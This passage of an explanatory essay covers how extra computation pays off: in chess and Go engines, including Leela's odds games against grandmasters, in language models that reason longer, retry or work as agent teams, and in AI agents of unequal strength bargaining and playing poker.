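In the middle range, a player with twice as much computation won about two-thirds of its games. Jones points out that the same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. This is the raffle version of Tullock's contest, with d = 1. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

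A program can also use computation during play, by searching further before each move. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to improve play with much less computation than training. Jones's proposed explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

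A program is trained once but searches in every game, so whether more training or more search uses less computation overall depends on how many games it plays. Suppose one program takes 1,000 units of computation to train and 15 units of search per game, and an equally strong one takes 10,000 to train and 1 per game. The second needs 9,000 more units for training but saves 14 per game, so it has used less computation in total after 643 games.

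Neumann and Gros later found similar results for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). If the same pattern holds in Go, chess and shogi, they estimate that AlphaZero could have reached a higher rating in those games with the same training computation and networks up to 100 times larger. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, which can be a serious disadvantage when players have limited time.

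*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Neumann and Gros also noticed that a constant Elo gain per tenfold increase in computation means that strength grows as a fixed power of computation. In the terms used here, d stays the same until play approaches the ceiling. The gains from search during play level off sooner. In Jones's data, extra search improved a given network along an S-shaped curve, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) shows that a formula fitted to the first part of this curve can predict the rest.

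### Starting without a rook

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with some pieces missing, offer a way to measure how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes the blogger titotal's odds games against Stockfish 14. With a rating of about 1100, roughly 2,450 points below Stockfish, titotal had an estimated 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning a normal game. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, by trading off most of the pieces. Removing the rook helped a great deal, although titotal was also learning from game to game.

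Stockfish is not designed for odds games, in which the stronger side starts with missing pieces. An engine that expects perfect replies evaluates every move as losing, so it has little basis for choosing the moves a human would find hardest to answer. The volunteers behind another engine, Leela Chess Zero, therefore trained networks specifically for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that one of these networks, starting each game without a knight, won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost 2.

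The table lists later results by handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a missing knight is worth about 3 pawns, a rook 4 and a queen 8. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and in bullet even less. In the classical games, each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Leela's score |
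|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 (88%) |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5 out of 14 (68%) |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Blitz | 44.5 out of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | Classical | 22 out of 31 (71%) |
| Queen, against an opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 out of 34 (41%) |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | 50% |

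Kaufman reports the Nakamura results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize challenge in which Xiong was the only player to come out ahead. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and it still took several days for anyone to win the prize.

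Time to think is a human's best defence against a chess engine. When Leela started without a rook, it played about as well as a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games, although it moved at blitz speed in both. When it started without a knight, the grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six of ten blitz games and drew the rest, but lost none of four other games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Grandmaster Joel Benjamin then led Leela 4–3 with one game left in an eight-game classical match, again with Leela starting without a knight (Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025).

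In the classical games at rook odds, Leela made positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. In all five human wins, the player had an accuracy score of at least 97% when Stockfish checked the moves, while some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela Chess Zero estimates that a human would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at classical speed with rook odds, and about 2600 with knight odds. These figures are based on few games, especially at knight odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, warns that such statistics probably overstate Leela's strength.

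The comparison with titotal's games suggests that what an engine searches for matters as well as how much it searches. Leela's odds networks gained a lot from learning which positions people handle badly. Against an opponent who makes no mistakes, that knowledge would be useless and the missing rook would decide the game.

### Chess as a model for designing machines

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines at an accelerating pace. In a January 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog, he pointed out that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If machine design works the same way, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer.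 Intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly, in proportion to T × log T, where T is time.

Felten thought this plausible but not certain, and argued that people who predict an explosion must explain why machine design would be different. The estimates of returns to AI research effort are more direct evidence, and most imply much faster growth than his formula does.

The straight line also depends on the scale. A program that gains 400 Elo points a decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each decade, so its odds grow exponentially. DeLong raised the same objection to measuring chip research in percentages. Elo points are convenient for predicting the results of games, but they don't measure how much a smarter machine would add to research.

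Chess is also a closed game in which players cannot invent new pieces. Researchers can build new instruments, so the ceiling in machine design may be much further away or may move as research advances. Chess players also see the whole board, so they lose because they misjudge a position, not because they lack information. When rivals can hide information, extra thinking may help less than in chess, unless it helps a competitor uncover it.

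Finally, the two sides in chess start with equal forces, so the weaker player can hope for a draw by avoiding mistakes. A company that enters a market years after its rival may have no such safe option. Odds games remove the equal start but keep the fixed rules and the visible board, so they cannot show how much skill would make up for fewer resources in a contest without those features.

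## What longer thinking buys a language model

A language model thinks mostly by writing, rather than by searching through positions as a chess engine does. It can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and every token takes some computation. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer.

A language model can think more in three main ways. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, make many separate attempts at the same problem, or run as a team of agents, which are copies that work at the same time and exchange messages. A million tokens could cover one long attempt, ten shorter ones or a team of ten agents.

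### Equal gains for multiplied spending

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that OpenAI's 2024 launch charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed performance rising roughly with the logarithm of inference compute. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 12 points, adding another 12 requires going from 10 million to 100 million.

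A likely reason is that problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a model works on 500 problems. Its chance of solving a problem in a single attempt is 1 in 10 for each of the easiest hundred, 1 in 100 for the next hundred, and then 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for each successive hundred. On average, the model would solve 76 problems with ten attempts at each, 174 with a hundred, and 274 with a thousand. Each attempt at a given problem is as likely to succeed as before, but more and more attempts go to problems that the model has already solved or hardly ever solves.

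In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models think for much longer than most tests allow and submit any number of answers. Most of the researchers are at the UK's AI Security Institute. The table shows the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Test | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
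|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests already had generous limits, so the new limits were less than twice as high. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied a lot between models. HealthBench is the clearest case of longer thinking not helping, since over 600 times as many tokens barely improved the results. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge. Willison (2024) quotes a similar point about translation, that a model that has never seen a language's idioms cannot work them out by reasoning.

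In chess, the strongest engines gained least from extra time, but newer language models mostly use it better than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept gaining at larger budgets. In a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. These tests are hard enough that even good models are far from the maximum score.

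### The value of a cheap check

More attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. A buyer who can check each attempt immediately can stop at the first success, like the firm that hired its consultants one after another. Each new attempt then has the same expected value as the first, provided the buyer learns nothing about the problem from the failures.

Failed tries usually give some evidence about whether the model can solve a problem. Suppose a solution is worth 100 and each try costs 5. On half of all problems the model has a 0.2 chance of success per try, and it cannot solve the other half. The first try is worth 10 on average. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is one the model cannot solve. After five failures the next try is worth only 4.9, which is less than it costs, so the buyer should move on to another problem.

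*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit of repeated attempts. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one worked for 56% of the problems. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The software came with tests that could identify the working solutions.

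Mathematical word problems had no such check. When a small Llama model made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one answer was right for 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4%. The researchers then had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Even with the method that improved most, a hundred times as much computation raised success only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

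Adding votes eventually stops improving accuracy because voting picks the most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and one wrong answer in 40%. With three votes the right answer sometimes wins by luck, but with a thousand it almost never does. If the right answer is the most common one, a moderate number of votes is enough to select it, and more votes add nothing.

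Automatic tests can be wrong too. In 11.3% of the software problems that Brown and colleagues used, the tests could give different results for the same solution. In a set of programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared models that were told whether each answer was right with models that were not. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a user who cannot check the answers, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any answer was right, and that user would not know which one to believe. Feedback helped less in software engineering and made no clear difference in the other three tests. In three of these four tests, the models could run code, which gave them some way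 to check their own work.

The researchers also worked out the effect of splitting the largest budget into ten separate runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did better with one long run. Hard mathematical problems seem to need a long attempt before a second attempt is worth making.

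In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate would be useless if nobody could tell which attempts had succeeded, but a laboratory that can recognise the successes can publish them and drop the rest. In research mathematics, a computer can check a proof if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. If all attempts used the same amount of computation, each result took about eleven attempts' worth.

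The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Mathematicians have to read the others, which takes much longer. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that OpenAI had found a sign error. As models produce more proofs, checking them may become the bottleneck.

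### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Thinking for longer can also make answers worse. In one task from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the prompt describes an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was less easily distracted.

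The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. The models picked up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They seemed to have a habit of using everything in the prompt, which is helpful in most tasks.

Gema and colleagues also collected five answers per question from models without telling them how long to reason, then ranked the answers by length. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Length may not have caused the errors, since a confused model may also write more. When the researchers told the models how long to reason, R1 showed no such decline but Opus 4 did, so longer reasoning itself seems to have hurt Opus 4.

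These tasks are artificial, and the models date from 2025. On ordinary arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer. But McFadyen and colleagues saw a related problem in newer models, which reached a good answer on HealthBench and then replaced it with a worse one. In software engineering, the models kept the right answer once they found it.

Training can teach a model when to stop reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. Before training, longer reasoning made their accuracy collapse. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for unnecessary reasoning raised accuracy slightly, to 77.1%, and the model used only 35 to 40 tokens.

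### The price of a solved task

A developer pays for training once, but thinking costs money every time the model answers a question. According to Gema and colleagues, Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that letting a model reason for longer can improve it more than making it larger. Ord has argued that most of the improvement from ordinary language models to the first reasoning models came from the ability to use longer reasoning. That part of the improvement costs money with each use. As with the Hex programs, the cheapest mix of training and inference depends on how often people will use the model.

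Brown and colleagues report that an attempt at one of the 300 software problems in their test set cost $0.0072 with DeepSeek's model, $0.13 with GPT-4o and $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table uses these prices to calculate the cost per solved problem in 2024.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 |
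| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 56.0% | $540 | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Five attempts by the cheapest model solved more problems than one attempt by either of the others, for less than a third of the money. But going from 5 to 250 attempts solved 79 more problems for another $529, or about $6.70 each. Someone who values a solution at $5 should therefore stop well before 250 attempts, even though the average cost per solved problem at that point is only $3.21. Stopping at the first success on each problem would reduce the bill, but the 132 problems that the model never solved would still cost $238.

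Current models take on much larger tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports results from SciUniverse, a test with 92 tasks in a mostly automated laboratory, such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements. Claude Fable 5.1 had both the highest pass rate and the lowest cost. It passed 45.3% of the tasks at an average of $40.61 per task, or about $90 per success. OpenAI's Astra passed 32.5% at about $161 per success, and Claude Opus 5 passed 30.5% at about $152.

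The jump from cents to tens of dollars may reflect larger tasks rather than diminishing returns to thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends comparing an AI system's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. By this measure, returns diminish only if the model has to spend a larger share of the human price. A model that spends $1 on a $100 job and $10 on a $1,000 job spends ten times as much, but 1% of the human price each time.

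Long tasks can also cost more per step, because a model has to take account of everything it has already read and written. If each step adds 10,000 tokens and the model reprocesses the whole text every time, it processes 550,000 tokens over ten steps and 2.1 million over twenty, almost four times as many. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's coding tool Codex limits this cost by condensing its text before it reaches 272,000 tokens, though condensing may lose details the model needs later.

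### What a team of agents adds

A team avoids some of this problem, since each agent can keep its own shorter text, but the agents have to tell each other what they find. Ord published *Swarm Scaling*, an essay on teams of agents, in September 2026. In the passages Clark quotes, using ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well, but each used half as many as the single agent, so the team could finish in half the time.

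If the same pattern holds for larger teams, a hundred agents would finish 9 to 23 times as fast as one and use 4 to 11 times as many tokens. Ord compares this inefficiency to duplicated effort among human researchers, which λ represents in the equation for research progress. He had hoped λ would be lower for AI agents, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, ask how large a team should be. In their main example, output per agent depends on the agents' skill and on three effects of team size. Dividing up the work helps a lot at first and then levels off. Agents build on what their colleagues have done, but each one's attention is spread over more colleagues. If y measures how well the agents coordinate, output per agent is highest when the team size is

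1.75 / (1 − y) − 1.

When y is 0.75, the best team size is six. In the paper's example, each worker produces 3.6 alone, 5.0 in a team of six and 4.8 in a team of twelve, so twelve workers produce more as two teams of six. Greater skill makes any team more productive without changing the best size. Better coordination increases the best size, which is 34 when y is 0.95 and has no limit when y reaches 1.

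Imas and colleagues put Ord's estimates for current AI between 0.48 and 0.68. With those values, the formula gives a best size of two to five agents. This is only a rough guide, because Imas and colleagues chose the 1.75 for illustration. They also point out that Ord's estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner.

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, compared 180 set-ups and found that teams of agents did much better on tasks with parts that could be done in parallel, but worse when each step depended on the one before. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, extended the comparison to 260 set-ups with equal computing budgets and found that the stronger a single agent was, the less it gained from teamwork.

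A Stanford test with older models had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, a single agent given the same amount of computing almost always did at least as well as five kinds of team. Teams did better when the researchers corrupted the text the agents worked from.

Some of these results may reflect poor organisation rather than a permanent limit. *s$^3$* (2026) trained agents to communicate. In a search task, four did almost as well as six agents trained to work alone. In a task where each agent held part of the information, groups of eight agents trained to communicate did far better than other groups of that size, but every method struggled with sixteen.

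Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the coding company Cursor had a swarm of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation. *Cursor Agent Swarms* compares the company's old and new ways of organising the agents, using the same model and task. The old swarm made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes), with more than 70,000 conflicts between them. The new one made 1,000 commits with fewer than 1,000 conflicts, and produced a working engine with less than a sixth as much code. Much of the old swarm's thinking had gone into undoing or repeating its own work.

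Mollick (2026, *The Dot and the Swarm*) had expected that people would have to design such teams carefully and would need time to learn how, but now thinks that AI systems are learning to organise themselves. If so, y could rise quickly.

The benefit of adding agents is hardest to judge for the largest teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents running at once solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so it is unclear how much the size of the group contributed. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, cited by Imas and colleagues, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Anthropic has tested teams of up to a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks. Larger teams scored higher, but the gains shrank as the teams grew.

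### When rivals can buy the same compute

Speed is worth most in a race. Suppose a result is worth 100 to whoever gets it first, and one agent needs 100 days and costs 5. In line with Ord's estimates, suppose also that four agents would take half as long and cost twice as much in total, and a hundred agents would take a tenth as long and cost ten times as much. If two rivals use one agent each, they finish together, and each expects 50 − 5 = 45. If one switches to four agents, it is certain to win and keeps 90, so the other has a reason to use nine. If this continues until both use a hundred, each spends 50 and expects to gain nothing. The result arrives 90 days sooner, which may or may not be worth the extra 90 they spend between them.

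Most work is not a race for one prize. For example, a firm that uses AI to write software sells to many customers, and its rivals can do the same. In Imas and colleagues' model, any firm can run as many copies of an AI system as it likes at the same cost per copy. If the output sells for more than that cost, more firms enter until the price falls to the cost of the computation, and customers keep most of the gain.

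Skilled people can earn more than this because nobody can copy them, but AI reduces that advantage. In a model by Imas and colleagues, human specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 when AI systems about as capable as the average person become available, although all the specialists keep their jobs. The researchers present this as a scenario rather than a forecast.

Their model takes the cost of running AI as given, but a developer with the best model could charge more than the computation costs. The 2024 software prices suggest a limit to this markup. Customers who could test the results solved more problems with five cheap attempts than with one expensive one. They would pay extra for a stronger model only if it solved problems that the cheap one could not, or if they needed the answer sooner. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that heavy use of inference compute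 would also reduce the impact of the first human-level models, presumably because each copy would be expensive to run.

If everyone can buy the same thinking, the gain tends to go to whoever owns something scarce that makes the thinking useful. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. The tokens may also have improved the experiments, but a laboratory with more chips for running experiments could probably do more with the same ideas.

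A good way to check answers can be just as scarce. If two firms pay the same price for the same model, but only one has thorough software tests or a laboratory to try out proposals, that firm can stop at the first answer that works, while its rival has to guess which answer is right.

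## AI agents of unequal strength in direct competition

In the trading experiments with AI agents, a more capable agent profited mainly when the other agents were less capable. Researchers have also had models of different strengths bargain over prices, play poker, and write programs that compete with each other.

A stronger agent can win for different reasons. Suppose a seller would accept $30 for a bike and a buyer would pay up to $70. The seller's agent might get $60 by opening high and conceding slowly. It might get $80 because the buyer's agent mistakenly ignores its limit. Or it might notice that the buyer's agent always splits the difference, and raise its asking price accordingly. A stronger agent for the buyer would refuse to pay $80 and stop splitting the difference, but it might still pay $60.

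### A marketplace run by Claude

In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the others without consulting its owner. The researchers ran four versions of the marketplace at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

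Many items sold in more than one market, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Over about five deals per person, using Opus instead of Haiku was worth roughly $14 in better prices. But if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain and the buyer's gain would almost cancel, and the average price would rise by only 23 cents. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which could benefit both parties to those deals, unless Opus only got to them before a Haiku agent did. Anthropic notes that the price difference may overstate Opus's advantage in bargaining if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

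People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. A difference of a few dollars per deal is hard to spot when the items vary so much in value. People may therefore see little reason to pay for a better agent, even when it would earn them more than it costs.

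### Bargaining over cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and homes. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. The buyer could accept, reject or keep bargaining for up to 30 rounds.

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best negotiators. When it bought from three weaker models, they got 7% to 14% less than R1 got when it sold to a copy of itself. When it sold to them, they paid only 1% to 2% more than R1's copy did. One likely reason is that R1 gave its copy a discount of only 6%, so even a weak buyer who paid the full retail price would pay only slightly more than the copy, while a weak seller could accept a much lower price.

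The figures for sellers measure reductions in price, and the percentage loss of profit can be far greater. If a seller's costs are 80% of the price, a 14% price cut removes 70% of the profit. The averages also mostly reflect the homes in the sample, since the average payment was over $1.4 million.

Some of the weaker models' losses were blunders. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. For R1, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. Other losses came when a buyer revealed a budget above the retail price and the seller exploited the mistake by raising its offer to match, which the buyer accepted.

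Other models have habits that a tough negotiator could exploit even when they make no such slip. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that calculate with probabilities) in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers.

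### When both sides upgrade

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models over the quantity and price of a product. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and the seller did not. Both agents had instructions never to accept a loss, but when the weakest group of models negotiated, one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of cases. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Nearly all the loss-making deals came from two older models that do not reason at length before they answer.

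Avoiding blunders therefore gives a strong model an advantage over a weak one, but not over another strong one. This advantage is also the easiest to remove, because a simple program can check whether a deal would make a loss before the agent accepts it.

The table shows the buyer's share of the combined profit when Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
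|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Each side did better with GPT-5.2, whatever the other side used. When only the buyer switched from GPT-5-mini, its share rose by about 10 points, and when only the seller switched, its share rose by about 7. But when both switched, the buyer ended up with slightly less than before and had a more expensive model to pay for. Mixed pairs captured about as much of the possible combined profit as pairs of identical models, so the stronger model's gain came mostly from the other side's share. As in the simple Tullock contest, the upgrade has a positive private return but a joint return close to zero.

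GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly because it held out longer. In this experiment, every extra round reduced what the deal was worth to both sides. Across all the models, negotiations lasted about three rounds, while perfect bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average. The delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible profit, depending on how much value the deal lost per round.

Who could afford to wait mattered more than who had the better model. In the mixed GPT pairs, the buyer got about 67% when delay was cheap for the buyer and expensive for the seller, and 26% when it was the other way round. Across the main experiment, the cost of delay accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the tested factors could explain, and the model's capability for 8%. (All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation, so most of it remains unexplained.)

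Liang and Xu also paired the best models of three companies with each other. Only 3 of these 1,440 negotiations ended in a loss for either side, but the profit was often split unevenly. Gemini 3 Pro got 79% of the profit when it bought from Qwen3-Max, while Qwen got 61% when it bought from Gemini. Gemini typically opened by demanding more than 80%, and Qwen conceded too easily as a seller. Better offers can therefore still earn a model a larger share when neither side blunders. In theory, two perfect bargainers would divide the profit according to what each knows and how much each loses from delay, so this advantage would disappear too. The strongest models tested were still far from bargaining this well.

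### Learning how the opponent works

A weaker competitor can try to make up for lower ability with information about its rival. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested this with programs that language models had written to play competitive games. A model watched a hidden program play and could write test opponents to see how the program reacted. It then tried to write a program that behaved the same way. The best model closed 72% of the gap between the behaviour of a simple starting program and that of the hidden program, and the weakest closed 34%.

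Next, the researchers had five models write programs to beat 20 of these hidden programs in four games. Each model played five rounds of 30 games and could improve its program after each round. Sometimes it was given only the rules of the game, sometimes also a reconstruction of the opponent's program, and sometimes the opponent's actual code. All five models won most often with the actual code and least often with only the rules.

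The strongest model, GPT-5, gained the least from the code. The code helped it at first, but GPT-5 soon learned how to win from the results of earlier rounds, even when it had only the rules. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast hardly improved without the code, so it remained useful to them until the end.

If a strong player can work out its opponent's strategy during play, being told the strategy at the start raises its average win rate less in a longer contest. Suppose the player wins 50% of games for two rounds, then works out the strategy and wins 80%. Over five rounds, it averages 68%, so knowing the strategy from the start would add 12 percentage points. Over a hundred rounds, it would add only 0.6. A weak player that never works out the strategy might win 30% of games without being told it and 60% after being told, a gain of 30 points however long the contest lasts.

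The statistical evidence that weaker models gain more is less solid than it looks. For each model, the reconstructed code tended to help most against the opponents it had struggled against when it knew only the rules. But a model that already wins 95% of its games can gain at most 5 percentage points, and a model that was unlucky without the code will seem to gain more from having it. Comparing the models with each other is more relevant, but there were only five models.

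Getting this kind of information also takes ability. Stronger models reconstructed programs more accurately and designed more revealing tests, while a weaker one often tested with an opponent that did nothing. Rahmani and colleagues report no reconstructions by DeepSeek-v3.2, one of the five models in the contest, so it may have used another model's work. A weak competitor probably benefits most when someone else has already studied the rival.

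The researchers also used the opponents whose programs had been easiest to reconstruct, and those opponents never changed. A real rival who kept losing could change strategy, making the information out of date.

### Poker against models and against a specialist

In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models played 50 poker tournaments of 20 hands each at the same table. Claude Opus 4.6 won 14 tournaments, about twice as many as expected by chance. Its winnings averaged $315 in chips per tournament, about three times the standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Grok 4 came second with an average of $74, which could be luck. The next four models were statistically tied, and Kimi K2 was clearly last.

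Singla and colleagues also scored nine skills, such as choosing bet sizes and reading opponents. Grok had the highest average score and Claude only the fifth highest. This may be because the average weights every skill equally, although some probably matter much more than others.

The models ranked differently against a program built for poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against it. The table shows some of the results, corrected for luck, in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.

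| Player | Result per 100 hands | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | $72 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | $612 |
| A player who always folds | −64.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | $403 |

General progress clearly helps, since the loss fell from 136 big blinds per 100 hands with GPT-4 to 16 with GPT-5.3 in less than three years. But the differences among the best models are too small to rank them reliably. The higher reasoning setting reduced GPT-5.3's loss by 2.2 big blinds per 100 hands, which may be chance. If the gain is real, it saved 110 big blinds over the match and cost another $753, so the extra reasoning would pay for itself only if a big blind was worth about $7 or more.

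Grok did about as badly as a player who always folds, although it had come second in *Poker Arena*. Two-player poker is a different game, and Grok may have been lucky earlier. It was also the most aggressive of the seven models, and frequent raising can win money from players who fold too easily but lose it to a player who doesn't.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploiting an opponent differs from avoiding mistakes. Against someone who plays each option a third of the time, every choice does equally well on average, so none is a mistake. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always choosing paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. But an opponent can beat a player who always chooses paper by playing scissors.

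The specialist program plays a strategy that is almost impossible to exploit, and it does not adapt to its opponents. It therefore wins only from outright mistakes, such as misreading a hand, which GPT-5.3 did about 2% of the time. GPT-5.3 also has habits that an adaptive opponent could exploit to win even more than the program does. For example, it re-raises only with its very best cards, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. Two perfect players would break even in the long run.

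Written advice can replace some ability in poker too. In results from May 2026 listed in Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL*, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, the same as a set of written poker rules used without a language model. When GPT-5.5 was given those rules, it lost 5.7. Claude Opus 4.6, which was weaker without the rules, gained more from them, and its loss fell from 20.4 to 8.0.

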